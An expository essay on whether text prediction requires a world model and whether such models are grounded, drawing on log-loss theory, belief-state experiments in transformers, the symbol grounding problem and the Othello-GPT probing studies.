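# Does predicting text well require a model of the world, and is such a model structure without grounding?

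## Two questions about models trained only on text

A large language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings, that learns from an enormous collection of text. For the main part of its training, its only task is to give probabilities for what comes next at each point in a text. The resulting programs can answer questions about geography, chemistry and the plots of novels, and researchers disagree about how they do this. Some hold that the networks imitate the surface of their training text. Others think that predicting text well requires something like a model of the world that the text describes. A second dispute, older than language models, is whether a system that has received only words could have internal states that are about the things those words name.

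The test case for both disputes is the text-only model, a language model that learns from text without images, sensors or actions. Current products do not fit this description. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, divide the training of a modern language model into three stages: predicting text, learning from instructions paired with good responses, and learning from people's preferences between alternative responses. The leading models also learn from images and from the use of tools. These additions make both disputes harder to settle. If a model trained on photographs of horses has states that stand for horses, nobody can tell whether text alone would have been enough.

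### Next-token prediction and log loss

Language models split text into tokens, which are words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. Next-token prediction means assigning a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far. Jurafsky and Martin give a simplified example in which only four tokens can follow "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

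Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty, called log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If the next word is "all", the penalty is −log₂ 0.44, or about 1.18 bits; if it is "that", the penalty is about 3.64 bits. The penalty is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and rises to infinity as that probability falls to 0. Training adjusts the network's settings to lower the average penalty over the whole collection.

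To see what a low average demands, suppose that the four words really follow the phrase with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Write p(x) for the true probability of word x and q(x) for the model's. The expected log loss then splits into two parts:

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log (p(x)/q(x))

The first term on the right is the entropy of the source, the unpredictability that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. It does not depend on the model. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative. The natural logarithm of any positive number z is at most z − 1, so the sum of p(x) ln (q(x)/p(x)) is at most the sum of q(x) − p(x), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. Equality holds only when q(x) = p(x) for every word. Expected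 log loss therefore reaches its minimum only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones.

| Probabilities for "all", "the", "your", "that" | Expected log loss (bits) | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 (true) | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 0.44, 0.33, 0.15, 0.08 | 1.79 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 each | 2.00 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 3.34 | 1.75 | 1.59 |

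The predictor in the last row correctly ranks the most likely word first but still does worst, because it gives almost no probability to words that turn up half the time. A low loss requires accurate probabilities for unlikely continuations as well as likely ones.

The same arithmetic applies to whole documents, because the probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, show that the expected loss per token, multiplied by the length of the document, equals the entropy of the source plus the divergence between the true and the predicted distribution over documents. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) contains the same identity for strings of varying length. Nobody knows the entropy of human writing, so nobody can tell from a model's loss how far the model is from the optimum. *Establishing a Scale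 for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) estimates the entropy at about 0.71 bits per byte, a byte being roughly one English letter. But that figure is the lowest loss among the models compared, so the true entropy could be lower.

A real network may also be unable to reach the optimum. Cao and Vempala give the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". The right continuation depends on arithmetic, and once the numbers are large enough, a network of limited size will fail, however much text it has processed. But they also prove a result about recurrent networks, which carry a working memory forward from token to token. Minimising next-token loss, at a suitably chosen network size, yields a model whose output is hard to distinguish from the training text. No test of bounded size that examines a fixed number of tokens at a time can reliably tell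 the two apart. The theorem covers only the model's output, and neither it nor the decomposition of the loss shows how the network arrives at its probabilities.

### What counts as a world model

Accurate predictions alone cannot show that a system has a model of anything. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a programmer could write a table listing every sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe and the resulting board. A program that looked up its answers in this table would predict perfectly, but it would be unhelpful to say it has a model of the game. Their definition therefore concerns what happens inside a network.

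They explain it with an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner. A camera turns the state of a living room into an image, and a network turns the image into commands for the motors. Suppose that a simple calculation on the network's activity, partway through, gives the robot's position on a floor plan. That position is a simplified state of the world. In symbols, the requirement is

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

where w is the state of the room, α is the camera, f₁ is the first part of the network, g is the calculation that reads off the position, and φ is the simplification from room to floor plan. Marking the robot on the plan by looking at the room must give the same answer as photographing the room, running the first part of the network and applying g. Both g and φ have to be simple. Without that restriction anyone could pick a g complicated enough to do all the work itself, and every network would contain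 a model of everything.

Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude uninteresting cases. The world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function computes the position directly from the camera image. It is "emergent" only if the output does not already contain it in an equally simple form, which excludes a network whose task is to report the robot's position. It is "causal" only if the internal state predictably affects some aspect of the output. They do not require the network to be able to simulate the results of actions, and they describe their criteria as relatively weak. They also allow for approximation, so a network can meet the definition while relying on shortcuts for part of its work.

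Researchers check such conditions with probes and interventions. A probe is a simple function, usually linear, that they fit to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity, using examples where they already know that quantity. An intervention is a change they make to the internal activity to see whether the output changes as expected. A probe alone is weak evidence, because a network has thousands of internal values, and some linear function of them may well pick out a feature of the world that the rest of the network doesn't use.

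Research on the sentiment neuron used both probing and intervention. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 internal units on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network learned only to predict the next byte, and the reviews were not labelled as favourable or unfavourable. When the researchers fitted probes to the trained network, they found a single unit that tracked sentiment. A threshold on that unit sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 units. They then held the unit at 1 or at −1 while the network generated new reviews. At 1 it produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 lines such as "A waste of time and money", though some of the negative reviews still contained favourable sentences.

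In Li and colleagues' terms, the world here is the reviewers and their feelings, the simplified state is whether a reviewer was pleased, and g reads one unit. The model is emergent because the task is to predict the next character, not to identify an opinion. It is causal but incomplete, because a reviewer's mood does not determine the next letter. Li and colleagues mention one later paper that questions how much the unit contributes to prediction, but they regard its results as unclear. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a similar representation in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and also uses interventions to test it.

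It is harder to decide whether the sentiment model counts as learned. No single character of a review reveals its sentiment, so the network does more than read off individual characters. But Radford and colleagues also cite an older classifier that works directly from short sequences of words and scored 91.87% on the same film reviews. If a function of that kind counts as simple, the sentiment was already easy to compute from the text. The definition therefore depends on what we first choose to count as simple, and so does any claim that a particular network has a world model.

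### Structure and grounding

The sentiment unit tracks one quantity. A more elaborate world model would mirror many relations at once, as a metro diagram does. Each dot on the diagram stands for a station, and a line joins two dots exactly when trains run nonstop between those stations. The dots look nothing like stations and the distances are usually wrong, but the diagram correctly shows which stations are next to each other. A structural correspondence pairs internal states with outside things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. For example, a network trained on thousands of written itineraries might develop five internal states, one for each station on a five-station line, with neighbouring states for neighbouring stations.

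If the names are erased from the diagram of a five-station line, the leftmost dot could stand for either terminus, because reversing the whole pairing of dots with stations still matches neighboring dots to neighboring stations. The diagram also fits every other five-station line. Passengers don't notice this problem because names and signs tie their copy to one particular line. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) starts from the same problem. It argues that a correspondence alone is not enough to make a language model's states represent things in the world, but that a correspondence that plays an appropriate role in the system might be.

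Grounding is whatever connects a symbol or internal state to the thing it is about. The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the grounding problem its standard form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), where he imagines someone who has to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more characters, which lead to more definitions. Harnad thinks this would be difficult for someone who already speaks another language, though he notes that scholars who decipher ancient scripts manage something close to it by drawing on a first language and experience of the world. He thinks it would be impossible for someone with no first language. In a note he adds that access to all of Chinese literature would not help this learner, whose position is very nearly that of a text-only model.

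Harnad was criticising programs that manipulate arbitrary symbols by explicit rules. He did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and he hoped they would help solve the problem by learning to recognise things from sensory input. If "horse" and "stripes" were each connected to sight, "zebra" could inherit a connection through the definition "horse with stripes". But the networks in language models receive text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) observe that a language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, whose position relative to other vectors reflects how people use the word. The vectors are in that respect less arbitrary than Harnad's symbols, but they still seem to relate only to one another. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that a system does not represent the meanings of its symbols if its representations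 have statistical links to one another but none to physical or experiential referents. Whether text-only training leaves a system in that condition is a further question, since people in contact with the world wrote the text.

Harnad wants meaning that is "intrinsic" to the system, as opposed to "parasitic" on the meanings in our heads. By this he means that the system's states have their meaning whether or not anyone interprets them. The word causes confusion because metaphysicians often use it for a property that a thing has apart from its relations to other things. A coin's mass is intrinsic in that sense, but its price is not. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, even on an uninhabited island. That information doesn't depend on an interpreter, as Harnad requires, but it isn't intrinsic in the metaphysicians' sense because it consists entirely in a relation between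 smoke and fire.

Coelho Mollo and Millière use the word in Harnad's sense, and they note that meaning of this kind may well depend on how a system is related to its surroundings. They add that all forms of grounding are relational. A person's word "horse" also owes its meaning to relations, some of them to horses. So the complaint about a text-only model has to be that it has relations among its own states but lacks the right relations to anything outside, not simply that it has nothing but relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière call that outward connection referential grounding, to distinguish it from four other things that people mean by "grounding".

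### Why one answer does not settle the other

The first question, about prediction, is whether a network can achieve low log loss on text only if it has and uses internal states that correspond to a simplified state of the world that produced the text. The second, about meaning, is whether such a correspondence, where it exists, makes those states about that world without an interpreter's help. Proofs and experiments bear directly on the first question. The second also depends on what it takes for one thing to be about another, which probes don't measure.

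Even if a network had an excellent world model, the question about meaning would remain open. Radford and colleagues, for example, identified the sentiment unit by comparing its activity with reviews that people had already labelled, so the pairing of unit with sentiment came from outside the network. Someone who shares Harnad's doubts can accept all the experiment's results and still reply that the meaning was in the labellers' heads, just as passengers supply the names missing from a blank metro diagram.

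A system can also have grounding without a world model. Many smoke detectors use a small electric current that falls when smoke enters the chamber. Such a detector has almost no structure and nothing that deserves to be called a world model, but its current is connected to smoke whether or not anyone is home. On some theories of reference, a text-only model that relied on a patchwork of shortcuts might likewise have a few states that stand for things. Neither question is about understanding. Li and colleagues think that asking whether a network "understands" its input leads to misunderstandings, and Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that grounded states alone would be enough for understanding.

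## What perfect prediction requires, worked on a small hidden process

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon measured how well people can predict text. He asked a subject to guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time and revealed the right character after each mistake. The passage described a dim room, and the subject guessed 89 of its 129 characters correctly, counting spaces. After "a small oblong rea", the subject guessed the next ten characters correctly, completing "reading lamp" and the space after it. In another version, the subject kept guessing each character until correct, and got 79 of 102 on the first guess.

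Shannon used results like these to estimate the entropy of English. Someone who knew nothing about English would need about 4.75 bits per character, with an alphabet of 26 letters and the space. He estimated that a predictor that has read the previous 100 characters would need between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. He also pointed out that a record of the subject's mistakes contains as much information as the passage, because an identical twin who would make the same guesses could use the record to restore every letter. Better predictors leave shorter records, so predicting a text and compressing it are nearly the same task.

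Shannon thought his subjects relied on an enormous implicit knowledge of the statistics of English, including its idioms and clichés. A subject who expected a reading lamp in a dim room might instead have used knowledge of rooms, or might just have met the phrase "reading lamp" often. A count of correct guesses can't separate these two explanations.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, defended the more ambitious explanation for language models. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that predicting the next token well requires understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He granted that prediction is statistics, but he thought a system could compress those statistics only by working out what in the world produces them. He argued that a predictor could deduce people's thoughts, feelings and ideas from the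 text they write.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone can pick the prime numbers 89 and 97, multiply them, and write "8633, 89, 97". A predictor given only "8633" has to factor it to predict the rest. It also has to predict the results section of a scientific paper without having seen the results, which the scientist had when writing it. To predict people's mistakes, it has to work out which ones they will make, which requires a theory of those mistakes that the people themselves don't need. Yudkowsky concluded that the training task of OpenAI's GPT models is harder than being a human.

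One reader objected in the comments on the post that human brains also predict what the senses will deliver, and that a perfect version of that task would be just as hard. Yudkowsky replied that he only meant to answer people who think that a system trained on human text can't become smarter than its authors. Another reader saw no reason to believe that real networks would ever predict well enough for such examples to matter. Yudkowsky's examples do concern a perfect predictor, and he concedes in the post that GPT will not factor large numbers. The examples show that predicting text can demand more than human ability, but they don't show how well a given network will do it.

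### From low loss to belief states

The term "underlying reality" is vague, but the argument can be made precise using computational mechanics, a theory that physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. Suppose that a hidden Markov model generates the text. The model is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it emits a token and then either moves to another state or stays in the same one, with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. The predictor receives the tokens but not the states.

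A predictor minimizes expected log loss only if its probabilities equal the true ones after every text the machine can produce. So it has to tell apart texts whose continuations have different probabilities. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, group together histories that give the same probabilities to every possible future, however long, and call each group a causal state. *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* states two theorems about these groups. Knowing the group is as useful for prediction as knowing the whole history, and any other grouping that predicts equally well must subdivide these groups without mixing them. A perfect predictor must therefore distinguish all the causal states, though it may also make distinctions it doesn't need. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* notes that the same groups are enough for the best possible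 prediction under any reasonable penalty, not just log loss.

A belief state carries all the necessary distinctions. It consists of the probabilities that an optimal observer, who knows how the machine works, gives to the hidden states after reading the text so far. When a new token x arrives, the observer updates the belief by this rule:

b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) Tₓ(i, j) / P(x)

Here b(i) is the old belief in state i, and b′(j) is the new belief in state j. Tₓ(i, j) is the probability that a machine in state i emits x and moves to state j. P(x) is the sum of the numerators over all j, which equals the probability the observer gave x before seeing it. The rule applies Bayes' theorem using only the old belief and the new token, so if two texts lead to the same belief, the observer gives every continuation the same probability after either one.

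### Zero, one, random bit

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the rule with a machine called Zero-One-Random, which goes through three states in a fixed cycle. It emits 0 in the zero state, 1 in the one state, and either with equal probability in the random state. It might output 011010010011, for example. Someone who starts reading at an arbitrary point doesn't know which state the machine is in, so their initial belief assigns probability 1/3 to each state.

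Suppose the first token is 1. The zero state can't have produced it. The one state always emits 1 and then moves to the random state, so it contributes 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 to the new belief in the random state. The random state emits 1 half the time and then moves to the zero state, so it contributes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 to the new belief in the zero state. These contributions add to 1/2, the probability of seeing a 1. Dividing each by 1/2 gives a belief of 2/3 in the random state and 1/3 in the zero state. The next token is therefore 0 with probability 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

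The same calculation gives the other beliefs:

| Text so far | Belief in zero state | Belief in one state | Belief in random state | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three different beliefs give 0 a probability of 1/2: the one before any text, the one after 01 and the one after 10. A predictor that only had to predict one token could treat them as the same. But suppose the next token is 0. After 01, that 0 was the random bit, so the following token is certainly 0. After 10, it came from the zero state, so the following token is certainly 1. With no earlier text, the following token is 0 with probability 1/3. A predictor whose memory merged 01 with 10 would predict the next token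 equally well, but if that token was 0, it could do no better than give the correct following token a probability of 1/2. Its loss there would be a full bit higher than that of a predictor that kept the two apart. Training on the next token alone can therefore reward information about the distant future.

On this machine's output, a predictor that ignores the past has a loss of 1 bit per token. The loss falls to about 0.92 bits if the predictor uses the previous token, 0.67 if it uses the previous two, and 1/3 if it uses the previous three. No predictor can do better than that, because every third token is random. Only six strings of three tokens can occur (000 and 111 are impossible), and each of them reveals the state, so a table with six rows predicts perfectly after three tokens. Like the table of tic-tac-toe boards, it makes every distinction that prediction requires, but it would be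 odd to call it a model of the machine. The argument establishes which texts a perfect predictor has to treat differently, but not that a process inside the predictor resembles the one that wrote the text.

The example also makes Yudkowsky's point exact. The machine generates its text with three states, but an observer predicting that text from the beginning goes through seven possible beliefs, because the observer has to infer which state the machine is in.

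### Belief states in trained transformers

Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers develop belief states when trained only to predict the next token. One of their machines, Mess3, has three states, each paired with its own letter, A, B or C. At each step the machine stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter paired with the state it is now in with probability 0.85, and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

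A first letter A raises the observer's belief in the A state from 1/3 to 0.85, and a second A raises it to about 0.97. If B follows the first A instead, the beliefs become about 0.36 for the A state, 0.59 for the B state and 0.05 for the C state. The observer never becomes certain, and longer texts keep producing new beliefs. If we draw each set of three beliefs as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about a different state, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

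The transformer had four layers and read at most ten letters. At each position in a text, it carried a list of 64 numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer revised. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear probe that turned the final layer's 64 numbers into three belief probabilities. When they plotted these probabilities, they saw the fractal, which had emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the probe on 20% of the inputs and plotted the other 80%. To check that the probe wasn't imposing the shape, they kept the same beliefs but assigned them to the wrong texts. The probe then placed every text at the centre of the triangle.

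Mess3 is a weaker test than it appears from the picture, because the fractal could appear in a network that represents nothing beyond the next-letter probabilities. Given the machine's transition probabilities, the next letter is A with probability 0.114 + 0.659 × (belief in the A state), and the same formula holds for B and C. Anyone who has the correct next-letter probabilities can therefore recover the belief by subtracting 0.114 and dividing by 0.659, and a trained network has to produce those probabilities anyway.

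A second machine, Random-Random-XOR, separates the two possibilities. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and starts again. It has five hidden states and 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of pairs of belief states. A relation fitted to the distances between the true belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in these measurements (R² = 0.95), while one fitted to the distances between next-token probabilities accounted for only 31%. So the network kept distinctions that don't affect the probabilities of the next token but do affect those of later tokens.

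The probe recovered these belief states only from the activity of all the layers together, not from the final layer or any other single layer. That fits the theory, because the final layer only has to produce the next-token probabilities and can discard the rest.

This is good evidence that the information is present, but Shai and colleagues made no interventions, and they say they did not test whether the networks use these states to carry out the update rule. They also cite a transformer with weights chosen by hand by Rick Goldstein, which solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly although no linear probe can read the belief states from it. So perfect prediction doesn't require the linear form that appeared in training, and that form must be due to the way networks learn. These machines are also small, with three to five states and two or three tokens. A full belief state for a board game or a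 natural language would need more numbers than the residual stream holds, so a network could have one only in compressed form.

### A hidden variable planted in ordinary text

Nobody can write down the hidden states behind English, so the test is hard to repeat on real language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) instead added a hidden variable to text generated by Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and the text still looked ordinary. As the model generated each token, Jerpelea pushed its internal activity along one of eight unrelated directions. The hidden variable was the choice of direction, and its eight values formed a ring. At each token it kept its value with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbouring values, so it kept the same value for about 20 tokens on average.

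A second transformer, the student, has 110 million parameters and learned only from 400,000 such documents. For comparison, Jerpelea calculated the beliefs of an optimal observer who knows the ring and how each of the eight values changes Gemma's probabilities. A linear probe on the student's best layer recovered these beliefs with an R² of 0.49. The probe's top guess about the current value was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing and 76.2% for the optimal observer. Each token carries only about 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence about the variable.

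One control student learned from text without the pushes. Its R² was low, but it still guessed the current value better than chance because ordinary text had already exposed it to the eight directions. A second control learned from text in which the variable jumped to any of the seven other values with equal probability. Tracking the current value was just as useful for predicting that text, but there was no ring to learn. This student reached an R² of 0.41 on the ring documents, so most of the 0.49 reflects evidence in the recent tokens, and only the remaining 0.08 or so can come from knowing which value is likely to follow which. Jerpelea checked this on the part of each document before the variable first changes, where the ring can't help, and found that the second control did as well as the student trained on ring documents.

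Jerpelea also asked whether the student arranged the eight values in a ring. The average activity for each value formed a ring in the right order, but this would happen even if the student had learned nothing about the ring, because traces of the old value linger for a few tokens after a change, and the old value is always a neighbour. The obvious ring disappeared when the analysis used only the part before the first change. A search for a circular pattern still found one that explained 38% of the variation among the averages. Of the 2,520 possible ways to order eight values around a ring, the true order fitted best. For both control students, the true order ranked in the middle.

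This is the closest the belief-state experiments have come to natural text, and it supports the view that networks learn hidden dynamics as well as surface features. But the result comes from a single configuration, and Jerpelea did not intervene to test whether the ring affects the student's predictions. The variable was also one Jerpelea had added to the text, so it is an open question whether networks represent the variables behind ordinary English in the same way.

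### What a perfect predictor can ignore

Perfect prediction requires distinguishing two hidden states only if they give different probabilities for the text that follows. Suppose that Zero-One-Random gets its random bit from a coin in odd-numbered rounds and from a die in even-numbered ones, writing 1 when the die shows an odd number. This machine has more hidden states than the original, but its text has exactly the same probabilities. A predictor can therefore be perfect without keeping track of the coin and the die, and no probe could show that it had learned the difference from the text. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate any given process, and they expect a network to represent a minimal one.

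Even then, prediction fixes only which distinctions a model must make, not how it represents them. *The Computational Structure of Spike Trains* (2010), which applies the same theory to the firing of nerve cells, explains that the most compact summary of the past is unique except for relabelling. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) has a corresponding result for language models. A suitable summary of the past is enough for optimal token prediction, but a linear fit identifies it only up to an invertible change of coordinates. The person who built the machine chose the names "zero state" and "random state". For finite automata, knowing exactly which tokens are valid next provably recovers the automaton, but not the names of its states. Two accounts can also agree on every observation while describing different things, as Kepler's orbits and Newton's forces can for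 a single planet.

A more serious gap lies between the process that writes text and the world that text describes. In a hypothetical town, the weather is either wet or dry, and each day it matches the day before with probability 0.9. An honest diarist writes "wet" or "dry" every evening, and a liar always writes the opposite of the truth. Swapping wet and dry doesn't change the probabilities of this weather, so the two diaries follow exactly the same probabilities and have the same best predictor. That predictor has to track a variable with two values that tends to persist, but it can't learn from either diary whether "wet" was written on rainy days or dry ones.

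Real text is full of such complications. A predictor of detective stories has to keep track of where an invented detective is standing, and a predictor of bad advice has to give the bad advice a high probability. So Sutskever's "underlying reality" is the reality of people writing, with their errors, jokes and lies. Keeping track of the weather improves prediction only as far as the weather affects what people write. That may be quite far, since a library contains thousands of diaries and insurance claims. But how much of the world text reflects depends on what people write down, and the argument from optimal prediction doesn't settle that.

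### Storing a state or computing it again

A recurrent network predicts from its working memory alone, so if two texts leave it with the same memory, it must give each continuation the same probability after both. A perfect recurrent predictor therefore needs a different memory for any two texts whose continuations have different probabilities, such as 01 and 10 above. Recurrent networks are the case where the argument establishes something about their internal state.

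The conclusion carries over less easily to transformers, because a transformer can access the whole context at every position. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* that a recurrent model must carry forward whatever later beliefs depend on, but a transformer can recompute the belief from the context when needed. Shai and colleagues also describe the implication for transformers as much less obvious, and present it as a hypothesis that their results support.

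In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how a one-layer transformer computes beliefs for machines of the Mess3 type. The update rule processes letters in order, but a transformer's attention combines information from all earlier positions at once. The network in effect starts from the belief it would have without any text, then adds a correction for each earlier letter as if that letter were the only evidence. Corrections from older letters count for less, and in one of their machines the weight shrinks by a factor of 0.55 with each step back. The resulting beliefs form a fractal that differs slightly from the correct one, because separate corrections can't capture how the letters interact as evidence. The part of the layer after attention then brings these beliefs close to the optimal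 observer's.

In some cases a transformer may predict with an even simpler method. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a one-layer transformer on text from a single three-state machine. Its attention went mostly to a few recent tokens, and the weights it used to turn its activity into predictions nearly matched those of the best linear rule for the last eight tokens. This network applied a fixed rule to a short window, much like the six-row table for Zero-One-Random, rather than maintaining a belief and updating it with each token.

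Dai and colleagues also gave text from 75 hidden Markov models to 12 language models that had never trained on such data. As the context grew, the language models' predictions generally approached those of an observer who knows the hidden Markov model. The researchers compared the language models with several standard methods, and none matched them in every setting. When they probed and intervened on the language models' activity, they found signals that drove the predictions, but also usable information in earlier layers that later layers bypassed. So we can't tell from good predictions which method a network uses, and a state that can be read from its activity may play no part in the result.

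### Memorising a finite corpus

The argument so far has been about expected loss, the average over all the text that a process could produce. Training uses a finite collection of text, on which the true probabilities do not give the lowest possible loss. Take a single string of 3,000 tokens from Zero-One-Random. An optimal observer who already knows the machine's position has a loss of one bit on each random token, or 1,000 bits in total. A predictor that has memorised the string gives every token a probability of 1, so its loss is zero.

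Natural text is in much the same position, because a context of more than a few words is usually unique. If it occurs once in the collection and "lamp" follows, nothing in the collection shows that "candle" would also have been possible. A memoriser does badly on new text. When developers use each text only once, a model can't memorise a passage before predicting it, so its average loss over that single pass measures how well it predicts unfamiliar text. This restores the connection between low loss and true probabilities, but it doesn't explain how a network trained on one continuation per context comes to treat similar contexts alike.

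Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, studied that problem with three artificial languages. In the simplest, each of 800 examples consists of a unique number, a colour word such as "dark red" and a shape word such as "small circle". The network has to predict one of eight labels, which for these words is "red circle". Log loss treats the labels as unrelated, so "red circle" is no closer to "red square" than to "blue star". According to a theory called neural collapse, such training should end with all examples of a label sharing one position in the network's last layer, and with the eight positions at equal distances from each other. The last layer would then retain no information about which labels share a colour.

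The networks did move towards that arrangement, but they formed a different one first. After 30 passes through the data, examples that shared a colour or a shape lay closer together, and in some networks the pattern matched the shared attributes almost perfectly. By 10,000 passes this pattern had weakened, and the last layer had moved towards equal distances. The largest networks showed the clearest structure early on and the strongest collapse later. Structure also rose and declined in two other languages. In one, the classes of the subject and the verb jointly determined the class of the object. In the other, a tree of brackets determined which earlier word restricted the last one, and traces of the structure survived, most clearly in narrow networks. Earlier layers could also keep structure that was fading from the last layer.

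Zhao and colleagues reproduced the early phase in a much simpler model that adds up one vector per input word and has no attention or deep layers. They proved that, under certain assumptions about the starting point, the first step of training shifts the model towards the shared attributes. This structure comes from inductive bias, the kind of solution a learner tends to settle on when the data allow several. The lowest training loss can't explain it, because the networks lost much of the structure as they approached that minimum. In these experiments the bias came from the way training begins and from the parts that different inputs share.

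These networks were trained on the same examples thousands of times, and Zhao and colleagues don't know whether the later collapse would occur in models trained on each text only once. They also point out that the first few words of a document often recur in other documents with different continuations. Training on these short contexts, each with several possible next words, might help a network begin to learn the long ones.

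## A game board recovered from lists of Othello moves

The machines in Shai and colleagues' experiments had at most five hidden states. Othello has far too many positions to list, but the moves played so far determine the position exactly, so an experimenter always knows which position a predictor should be tracking.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Letters name the columns from left to right, and numbers name the rows from top to bottom. The game starts with black discs on D5 and E4 and white discs on D4 and E5, and Black moves first. A legal move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Black can open with D3, for example, which traps the white disc on D4 between D3 and D5. Some discs change colour many times in a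 game. A list of moves such as "F5, D6, C3" doesn't include the discs' colours, which determine the legal next moves.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, and nothing in the input showed that C4 and C5 are neighbours. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on a much smaller collection of championship games. The move the network ranked first was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

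To test whether the network had memorised games, the researchers retrained it without any game that began with C5, one of the four opening moves in their data. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was only 0.02%.

### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues first tried linear probes, which had to classify each square as black, white or empty. These probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer. Nonlinear probes, which were small networks with one hidden layer, were wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the seventh of the network's eight layers. But a nonlinear probe might itself have computed the board from traces of the moves, a concern that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also mentions. Li and colleagues partly addressed this concern by fitting the same kind of probe to an untrained network, where it was wrong on more than 25% of squares.

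Their intervention is stronger evidence. They gave the network an unfinished game and chose one disc to change, such as the one on E6 from white to black. They adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe's output matched the altered board, then let the next layer run. That layer partly undid the change because it also used activity from earlier moves, which they had not adjusted. So they repeated the adjustment at each remaining layer, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

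The researchers counted an error for each legal move missing from the predictions and for each illegal move among them. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors per case when they edited the network's activity and 2.68 when they left it unchanged. In another 1,000 cases, they altered the board to one that no legal game can reach, and the average with editing was 0.06. The network can't have learned from its training games which moves follow on those boards, so the edited activity must help determine the predictions.

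### Why "mine" and "theirs" are easier to read

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network but trained a linear probe to classify each square as empty, holding a disc of the player about to move ("mine"), or holding a disc of the opponent ("theirs"). This probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for the best linear probe for black and white.

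A short calculation shows why the choice of labels can matter so much. Let m be 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is theirs, and let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. Suppose that the network stores m and t separately, and that a linear probe computes am + bt + k, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases give a + b + k and −a − b + k, which add up to 2k, so k must be positive. The two white cases give a − b + k and −a + b + k, which also add up to 2k, so k must be negative, and no linear probe can meet both conditions. A nonlinear probe can combine m and t, so the worry about the first experiment was partly justified. The probe did some of the computation, though it may have only converted owners to colours.

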